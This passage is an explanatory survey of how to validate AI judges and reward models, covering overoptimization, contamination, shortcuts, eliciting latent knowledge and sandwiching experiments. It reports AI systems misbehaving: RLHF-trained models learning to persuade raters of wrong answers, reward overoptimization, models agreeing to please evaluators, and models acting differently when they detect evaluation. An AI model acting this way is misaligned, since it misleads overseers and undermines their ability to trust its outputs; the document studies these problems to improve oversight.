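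Malik and colleagues' larger study helps explain the disagreement, because they tried two uses of a reward model. In the first, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before this training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 raised this average to about 60, as long as they suited the language model. Top-scoring reward models often failed to improve it if their training had started from a different model, even one derived from the same base model. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompt also made results worse. They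 therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse how a policy changes during training. The probability of a response rises or falls depending on the difference

r(response) − average r over the policy's responses

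If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, because training depends on the differences between scores. Suppose one reward model always gives the better of two responses 1.01 and the worse one 1.00, so its accuracy is perfect. Another gives them 3 and 1, but reverses the scores on a tenth of prompts. On the other prompts, the second model initially pushes the policy towards the better response 200 times as strongly, so it may produce a better policy in a limited amount of training.

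Multiplying the first model's scores by 200 wouldn't help if the differences were small on some prompts and large on others, since it would enlarge both. The spread of scores also depends on which responses the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

Average accuracy can also hide rare but serious faults. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which test for a reward model's weaknesses, predict training results better than averages do.

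### Optimizing a score for too long

Suppose one in 1,000 responses is bad but contains a trick that makes a reward model give it the highest possible score. At most about 0.2% of random comparisons include such a response, so a reward model with no other faults would be at least 99.8% accurate. If a developer uses this reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, they will end up with a bad one about 1.6% of the time. That rises to 63% with 1,000 responses and more than 99% with 5,000.

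Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how continued optimization against a reward model affects true quality. They needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used one reward model, the gold standard, in place of people and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the response the proxy scored highest out of many. The gold score rose at first and then fell. They call this harmful effect overoptimization.

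For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The score R is relative to the start, and α and β depend on things like the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

and returns to its starting level at a d that is e, or about 2.7, times as large. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5. At a d of 8 it has dropped to about 1.3, and at 12.2 the policy is no better than before training. A developer who stops when the proxy score stops rising may have passed the peak long before.

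Picking the best of n responses shifts the distribution of a model's responses from the original by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses. Reinforcement learning can shift it much further. This may be another reason Malik and colleagues' test predicted choices among 16 responses better than it predicted training.

The formula also fits some methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods like DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of labelled comparisons but found no simple rule for how this changes the curve.

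Both studies of the curve used a model to measure true quality. A laboratory that wants to know when its own policy has passed the peak needs an independent measure, which often means asking people.

### When people are the target

Human raters can also become worse judges of a policy that has learned to please them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people assessed answers and programs written by models. The researchers found that training the models with an imperfect reward that stood in for human approval taught them to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade people even when the output was wrong.

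For comparison, the researchers trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the models had learned to give correct answers but not to explain them convincingly, so people often chose "unsure". Approval therefore failed as a measure of correctness in both directions.

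Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. In an invented example, 60 out of 100 answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 66. After training, 60 are still right, but raters now approve 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, for a total of 81. The share of approved answers that are right falls from about 82% to about 70%.

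The raters in this example might get every gold item right both before and after the training. Gold items measure how well someone judges ordinary responses, but the policy has learned to produce responses that raters like these tend to misjudge. Screening could still help the employer find the better raters, as long as the persuasive answers fool careful people less often than careless ones. But an accuracy measurement made before the training would no longer be valid for either a person or a reward model.

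Optimization pressure also reaches the two kinds of judge differently. InstructGPT's last stage optimized the policy against the reward model's scores, without new ratings from people. A flaw in the reward model could therefore affect the policy even if no person shared it. A weakness that most raters share would reach the policy through the labels used to train the reward model.

Checking the finished policy with the same sort of raters can catch the first kind of problem but will often miss the second. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this point about indirect tests of reward models. If human approval is both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated. The laboratory would do better to check some answers by a method that doesn't depend on how convincing they look, such as running a program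 or giving an expert much more time.

### Panels of judges

Employers often combine several raters' answers, and a laboratory can do the same with AI judges. Suppose three judges are each right about 70% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78.4%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time and two of the judges add nothing. If they behave like a single judge on half the items, chosen at random, and independently on the rest, the figure is 74.2%. Nine judges of this kind would reach about 80%, but no number of them could exceed 85%.

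The possible range is wider still. If no two judges ever erred on the same item, the majority would always be right. If exactly two judges shared every error, the majority would be wrong on 45% of items, more often than any single judge.

Different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when both models were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses a related measure that also accounts for agreement on right answers and the probabilities the models assign to answers.

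The first measure doesn't carry over directly to comparisons with only two possible verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong must agree. A laboratory would instead count how often both are wrong on the same item. Two judges with 70% accuracy would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, and on 30% if their errors were identical. This count requires labels, and on easy items it may be based on only a few errors. Judges that are rarely wrong together on easy items could still make the same mistakes on hard ones.

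Choosing each judge by its own accuracy can produce a worse panel. Under majority vote, three judges with 80% accuracy and identical errors are right 80% of the time, while three with 75% accuracy and independent errors are right 84.4% of the time. If the most accurate models also share the most errors, a laboratory that picks its panel from the top of a leaderboard may lose some of the benefit of having a panel.

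People also make the same mistakes as each other. Most hurried readers got the hard questions in *QuALITY* wrong, so a majority vote among them would usually have been wrong. An employer can give people more time, which solved most of the problem in *QuALITY*, or recruit people with different training. A laboratory can use AI judges from different developers, but their errors may still overlap if they are all highly accurate.

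## Other explanations of a good score and tests that separate them

A laboratory whose AI judge does well on easy items may take the score as a sign that the judge is generally competent. But the judge may have met the test items in training, or it may rely on a shortcut that works only on easy items. It may have learned to predict what the labellers would say, or it may behave differently when its input looks like a test. People can pass tests in similar ways, and each explanation suggests a further test:

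| Explanation of the score | A person who passes in the same way | A test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| General competence | An applicant who knows the subject | Harder items, which this applicant should also do well on |
| Memorized items | An applicant who has seen the answer key | Newly written items, altered wording |
| A shortcut | A student who always picks the longest option | Steps of rising difficulty |
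| Predicting the labeller | A student who writes what the examiner believes | Questions whose answers become known later, checks by experts |
| Recognising the test | A driver who slows down for the examiner | Test items that look like ordinary work |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a competent judge may also have memorized some of the items. Model judges most resemble human raters under the first explanation, though a competent person's skills are usually less uneven than a model's.

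### Memorized items

A model may score well because its training text contained test items, which researchers call *contamination*. Its developers may not know this, because nobody can read that much text, whereas an applicant who has seen the answer key knows it and probably remembers only some of the answers. Contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Developers who keep trying to improve on one benchmark also tend to adopt methods that suit it, which raises scores even if no test item leaks.

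The most direct check is to write new items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and checked that the new problems weren't harder. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time; guessing would give 20%.

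Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have a larger drop in accuracy, which suggests that these models had partly memorized the questions. But Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop.

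Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of leading models may have been more careful, or that these models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have kept the test questions away from that model alone. A simple calculation supports them. If a model has memorized a share m of the items and gets a proportion p of new items right, then

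score = m + (1 − m)p, which exceeds p by m(1 − p)

A model that has memorized a fifth of the items gains 10 points if its accuracy on new items is 50%, but only one point if that accuracy is 95%. So if a strong model scores no higher on the test than on new items, memorization added little to its score, which is what a laboratory needs to know, although the model may still have seen the test.

New items rule out recall of particular questions, but a shortcut that works on the old items will probably work on new ones of the same kind. New items also go out of date. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other websites, and these copies can end up in the text used to train later models. Zhang and colleagues initially kept their problems private for this reason.

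### Altered wording

Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones. A model that has only memorized a question's exact text should do worse on a paraphrase, while a model that can solve the problem should do about as well. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this on four benchmarks in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. In models trained on the original test questions, the score gap between original and reworded questions was 18.7 points larger than in the clean models they started from. In models trained only on legitimate training questions, the gap was about one point smaller than in the clean models.

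The method missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, because they had memorized the new wording. Newly generated questions did detect them, with an average gap of 33.4 points. Rewording can also change how hard a question is. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, even models that had not trained on the test questions did about 21 points worse on the reworded version. A laboratory that uses this test therefore needs such a model for comparison.

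Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on both versions. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. So contamination would hardly have affected a choice among these models, though it could still matter to someone who needed an accurate score. But a model with far more contamination than its rivals can rank too high. One that had trained intensively on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded version.

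The 47 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less clear. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) hid a word or an answer option in 513 MMLU questions and asked six frontier models to supply it. They found signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions. But their search for matching text flagged only 13.8% as contaminated, and they estimated that contamination raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject.

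*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models reproduced hidden options much less often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so reproducing an option doesn't prove that a model has memorized the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) claims that contamination has recently worsened sharply, even in models that have only been pretrained.

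### Shortcuts and rising difficulty

A model may apply a shortcut everywhere, whereas a student who always picks the longest option usually knows that this is a guess and will drop the habit if the longest option is absurd. The shortcut can be simple. In one task from Mallen and colleagues' study of "quirky" models, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the false rule is to answer "contradicts" whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". The researchers trained this error into their models on purpose, but they based it on a weakness that others had found in real datasets, where people writing contradictions often just add a negation.

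Testing a judge on increasingly difficult questions can expose a shortcut. Suppose a judge sees pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one flawed, and its shortcut is to reject any solution whose answer is an implausible size. The shortcut works on all pairs at the easiest level, 95% at the second, and 60%, 20% and 5% at the next three. The judge guesses on the remaining pairs. A second judge can follow the solutions, and its log-odds of a correct verdict fall by one at each level.

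| Level | Judge with a shortcut | Judge that follows the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 80% | 93% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 53% | 65% |

A laboratory that tested only the first two levels would slightly prefer the judge with the shortcut. The third level separates the two judges, but a laboratory that could label only the first two levels could not use this test to find out which judge it had.

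A sudden drop doesn't prove that a judge uses a shortcut either, because a competent judge can also reach the limit of its knowledge. The laboratory can test for a shortcut by building items in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer, as RM-Bench did with length and formatting. In our example, the laboratory would look for flawed solutions whose answers are a plausible size. This test can rule out dependence on that cue, but not on cues nobody has thought of.

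### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

A judge that makes no errors on easy items, has memorized no answers and uses no crude shortcut might still be predicting what people would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train the reporter on simple situations, in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully when, for example, a thief has tampered with the camera.

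Two reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The "direct translator" answers from the predictor's own information about the diamond. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the actions and the camera images. Their answers agree wherever people judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a false image, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

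The same problem could arise with an AI judge. Suppose the labellers are right about all the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. A judge that always reports the truth and a judge that always predicts the labellers' verdicts both score 100% on the easy items, but the second judge is right about only 60% of the hard ones. If the laboratory also used the labellers' verdicts as the answer key for the hard items, the truthful judge would score 60% and the second judge 100%. Mistakes in the easy labels also favour the second judge. If 2% of those labels are wrong in a predictable way, the truthful judge scores 98% and the second judge 100%. A reward model that reproduces such mistakes has met its training objective, which is to predict the raters' choices.

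The human simulator reasons from the evidence much as a person would, which may be easier to learn than how to extract the predictor's information. *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* stresses that the simulator isn't trying to look good to people. A student who writes what the examiner believes is usually knowingly concealing a different opinion, but the simulator doesn't need to have such a motive.

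Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. The labels could come from someone who staged the tampering and so knows what happened. But a reporter could then simulate a better-informed person who checks for every trick people know, and still miss one that only the AI system understands. Developers could instead favour simpler reporters, since simulating a person requires a model of everything the person knows. But if the predictor is very large and unlike human thinking, translating its information could be even more complicated than simulating a person.

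One of the remedies other researchers proposed for the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter could defeat this by choosing at random among possibilities that fit what a person would see.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that truthful answers may be the simplest pattern in the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. It also reports that in Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger models avoided some of the mistakes of the smaller models that labelled their training data. If labelling mistakes are scattered, the right answers may be easier for a model to learn than a list of exceptions.

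They reply that some labelling errors follow a simple rule of their own. For instance, if raters prefer a model that agrees with them, the model can easily learn to agree. Harris and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. After training with a reward that favoured agreement, the model wrongly accepted answers at a rate of 47.9%, about the same as before. They then trained other copies with a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed, and tested them with an evaluator described as impossible to sway. The rate fell to 21.6% on average, although three of the nine training runs hardly improved. These models could evidently distinguish the right answer from the one that pleased the evaluator, at least when the task was very easy for them.

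Christiano and colleagues also look for the worst case, which may not be the likely one. They reject any method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, but they find it plausible that training on easy questions would work in practice. Language models learn from human writing, so their internal concepts may be close enough to ours to make translation easy. We can't confirm this from the easy items, because both kinds of reporter give the same answers on them.

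Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model learns to label programs as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It might learn to find faults or to predict the engineer's labels, and the two differ only on faults too subtle for the engineer to see. They prove that if training depends only on the model's behaviour and doesn't favour some equally capable models over others, it may produce a model that predicts the evaluator (here the engineer) even when every label is right. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn, any fully capable model will predict the evaluator.

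The first result rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. A preference for simple patterns could favour either kind of model, so the theorem doesn't settle the first objection. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty, which means giving one's best guess, from truth. An honest judge can still get hard items wrong because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

### Questions whose answers become known later

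To separate a truthful judge from one that predicts people's answers, a laboratory needs questions that people get wrong but whose answers can be checked without relying on people's opinions. Sometimes it only has to wait for the answer. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet and corrected the calculated position by one degree. Anyone who had ranked rival calculations that August could have had their ranking checked a month later.

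A laboratory could similarly ask an AI judge which of two bug fixes engineers will have to undo within six months, or which of two experiments will replicate. It would store the judge's answers and collect the labellers' predictions at the same time. The most useful questions are those on which the judge and the labellers disagree. If the judge turns out to be right on 70 of 100 such questions, each with two possible answers, it must have used something other than a prediction of the labellers' answers.

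Scoring the judge against later outcomes also rules out memorized answers, provided that the outcomes came after the model's training. But the laboratory has to wait for them, and may have replaced the judge by then. Outcomes also depend partly on chance. For example, a bad software fix can stay in place because nobody uses that part of the program. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Later events also never settle many hard questions, such as whether a legal argument is sound, so the laboratory still has to assume that the judge does as well on those as on the ones it can check.

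### Non-experts supervise and experts check

Researchers can avoid waiting by choosing questions that are hard for some people and asking others for the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts use or train the model without help from the experts, and decide when they trust the results. The experts then check whether that trust was justified.

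Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants answered either 100 exam questions from MMLU or 100 questions about long stories from QuALITY. They had five minutes for each story, which wasn't enough to read it. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that often made mistakes.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
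|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, so they must often have noticed when it was wrong. But they were also overconfident. On most of the questions, the confidence of the weighted vote was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, yet only 81% of those answers were right for MMLU and 88% for QuALITY. The participants could not have found this out without an answer key.

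Bowman and colleagues list several limits. They used existing answer keys in place of experts, and they showed participants the right answer after each question, which real supervisors of hard items wouldn't get. They also left out one participant from each group of five for doing too well without the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to a more open task, in which non-experts direct a model that develops software. It measures success by how close the results are to those achieved under expert supervision.

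A laboratory could use the same design to test its method of validating a judge. Non-experts would test the judge on items they can check and predict its accuracy on harder ones, and experts would then measure that accuracy. If the predicted and measured accuracy agreed across several subjects, the laboratory would have direct evidence that its method works and that the judge doesn't merely repeat what non-experts believe. This test can't cover items that the experts also get wrong, and a judge that predicts the experts' answers would still look truthful on those.

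### Recognising a test

If raters spot gold items and take extra care with them, a good score shows that they can rate accurately but not that they usually do. Something similar can happen with models. Developers and outside testers have reported that the written reasoning of some recent models mentions that they may be under evaluation, and that models sometimes behave differently when it does. It is unclear how much this affects AI judges, which have to detect a test from the text of each prompt.

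The usual remedy is to make test items look like ordinary work. A laboratory can check the disguise by adapting the method Zhang and colleagues used on their new maths problems. It mixes test items with real ones and sees whether people, or the model itself, can pick them out. If they do no better than chance, recognition is a less likely explanation of the score. Easy items are hard to disguise because they may stand out among difficult work. The laboratory can also send the judge identical items with and without signs of a test, such as a benchmark's standard instructions. If the judge's verdicts don't change, those signs don't affect them, although others might.

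### No errors in 1,000 easy items

Suppose a judge gets all of 1,000 easy items right. If its true error rate on such items is p and the items are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate on easy items is below about 0.3%. If a judge makes no errors on n items, and n is large, this limit is about 3/n.

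This calculation uses only easy items, so it sets no limit on the error rate for hard ones. If hard items make up 5% of the judge's work, its overall error rate could be as high as about 5.3%. If they make up half, it could be as high as about 50%. Testing another 9,000 easy items without an error would lower the limit on the easy error rate to 0.03% but hardly change these overall figures. Testing 59 hard items without an error would put the hard error rate below 5% with the same confidence, if the laboratory could get reliable answers for them.

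Even the limit for easy items depends on the sample. If the 1,000 items are ten variants each of 100 questions, and the judge always gets all ten variants of a question right or all ten wrong, the limit is about 3%. If the items were in the judge's training data, the result is weak evidence of how the judge will do on new easy items.

### Why models are easier to study than people

Some of these tests work much better on models than on people. A person who sees a reworded question will remember the first version, but a model can answer each version without any memory of the other, so a tester can change one detail at a time. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study used this to catch mistakes. On MMLU, they restarted the conversation about twice per question, and some asked separately about each answer option to see whether the model contradicted itself.

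Testing models on a large scale also costs far less than testing people. Xiao and Cheng compared 47 models on 3,691 questions in both wordings. The same comparison with people would require nearly 350,000 answers. They could also check their method against 74 models whose training was known. To calibrate a test for leaked answers this way, an employer would have to leak the answers to some applicants and make sure the others never saw them.

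Developers can also examine a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several ways to do this, including probes and programs that learn to interpret those states. As described earlier, Mallen and colleagues' probes often found the right answer when the model's output was wrong. The same researchers also built a detector that learned what the internal states look like on trusted easy items and flagged unusual ones. On hard items, it distinguished the model's false answers from its truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

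But a probe trained on easy items has a problem much like the reporter's. Mallen and colleagues point out that it might track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, because the two are the same in its training data. Only a test on items with known answers can show which one it tracks. They add that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people or the model's output, as long as it makes different mistakes.

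### How researchers check AI graders

Much of the validation published in 2025 and 2026 is simpler than these tests. Researchers have people mark some of the answers and see how well an AI grader agrees with them. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested a grader on explanations of jokes, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) tested one on answers to detective cases. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored individual turns in the work of AI agents. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) checked short answers against reference answers.

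| Study | Grader | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* | GPT-4o | 92% | Not given |
| *Watson & Holmes* | GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| *ClawTrack* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kappa of 0.851 | Not given |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kappas of 0.93 and 0.97 | Kappa of 0.95 |

These graders agree well with people on average, but the averages don't show every weakness in the evidence. The joke grader was too lenient: it accepted 14.8% of the jokes experts had rejected, but rejected only 6.5% of those experts had accepted. *Watson & Holmes* compared five sets of grader instructions and kept the one that agreed best with people, which makes the final figure slightly optimistic. *ClawTrack*'s 200 scores came from only 50 turns, so they are not 200 independent observations.

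Agreement on the short answers was highest in maths, where correctness is clearest. Specialised subjects are more of a concern, as *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026) notes, although its own grader's total marks came within 10% of people's. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical method that estimates known biases, such as favouring long answers or a model's own work, together with the differences between AI and human graders.

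All of these checks treat human marks as the standard, so a grader that predicted the markers perfectly, mistakes included, would look ideal. To catch those mistakes, researchers could ask a more experienced marker, who isn't told which mark came from the model, to settle a sample of the disagreements. This marker should also review some answers on which the grader and the first markers agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.
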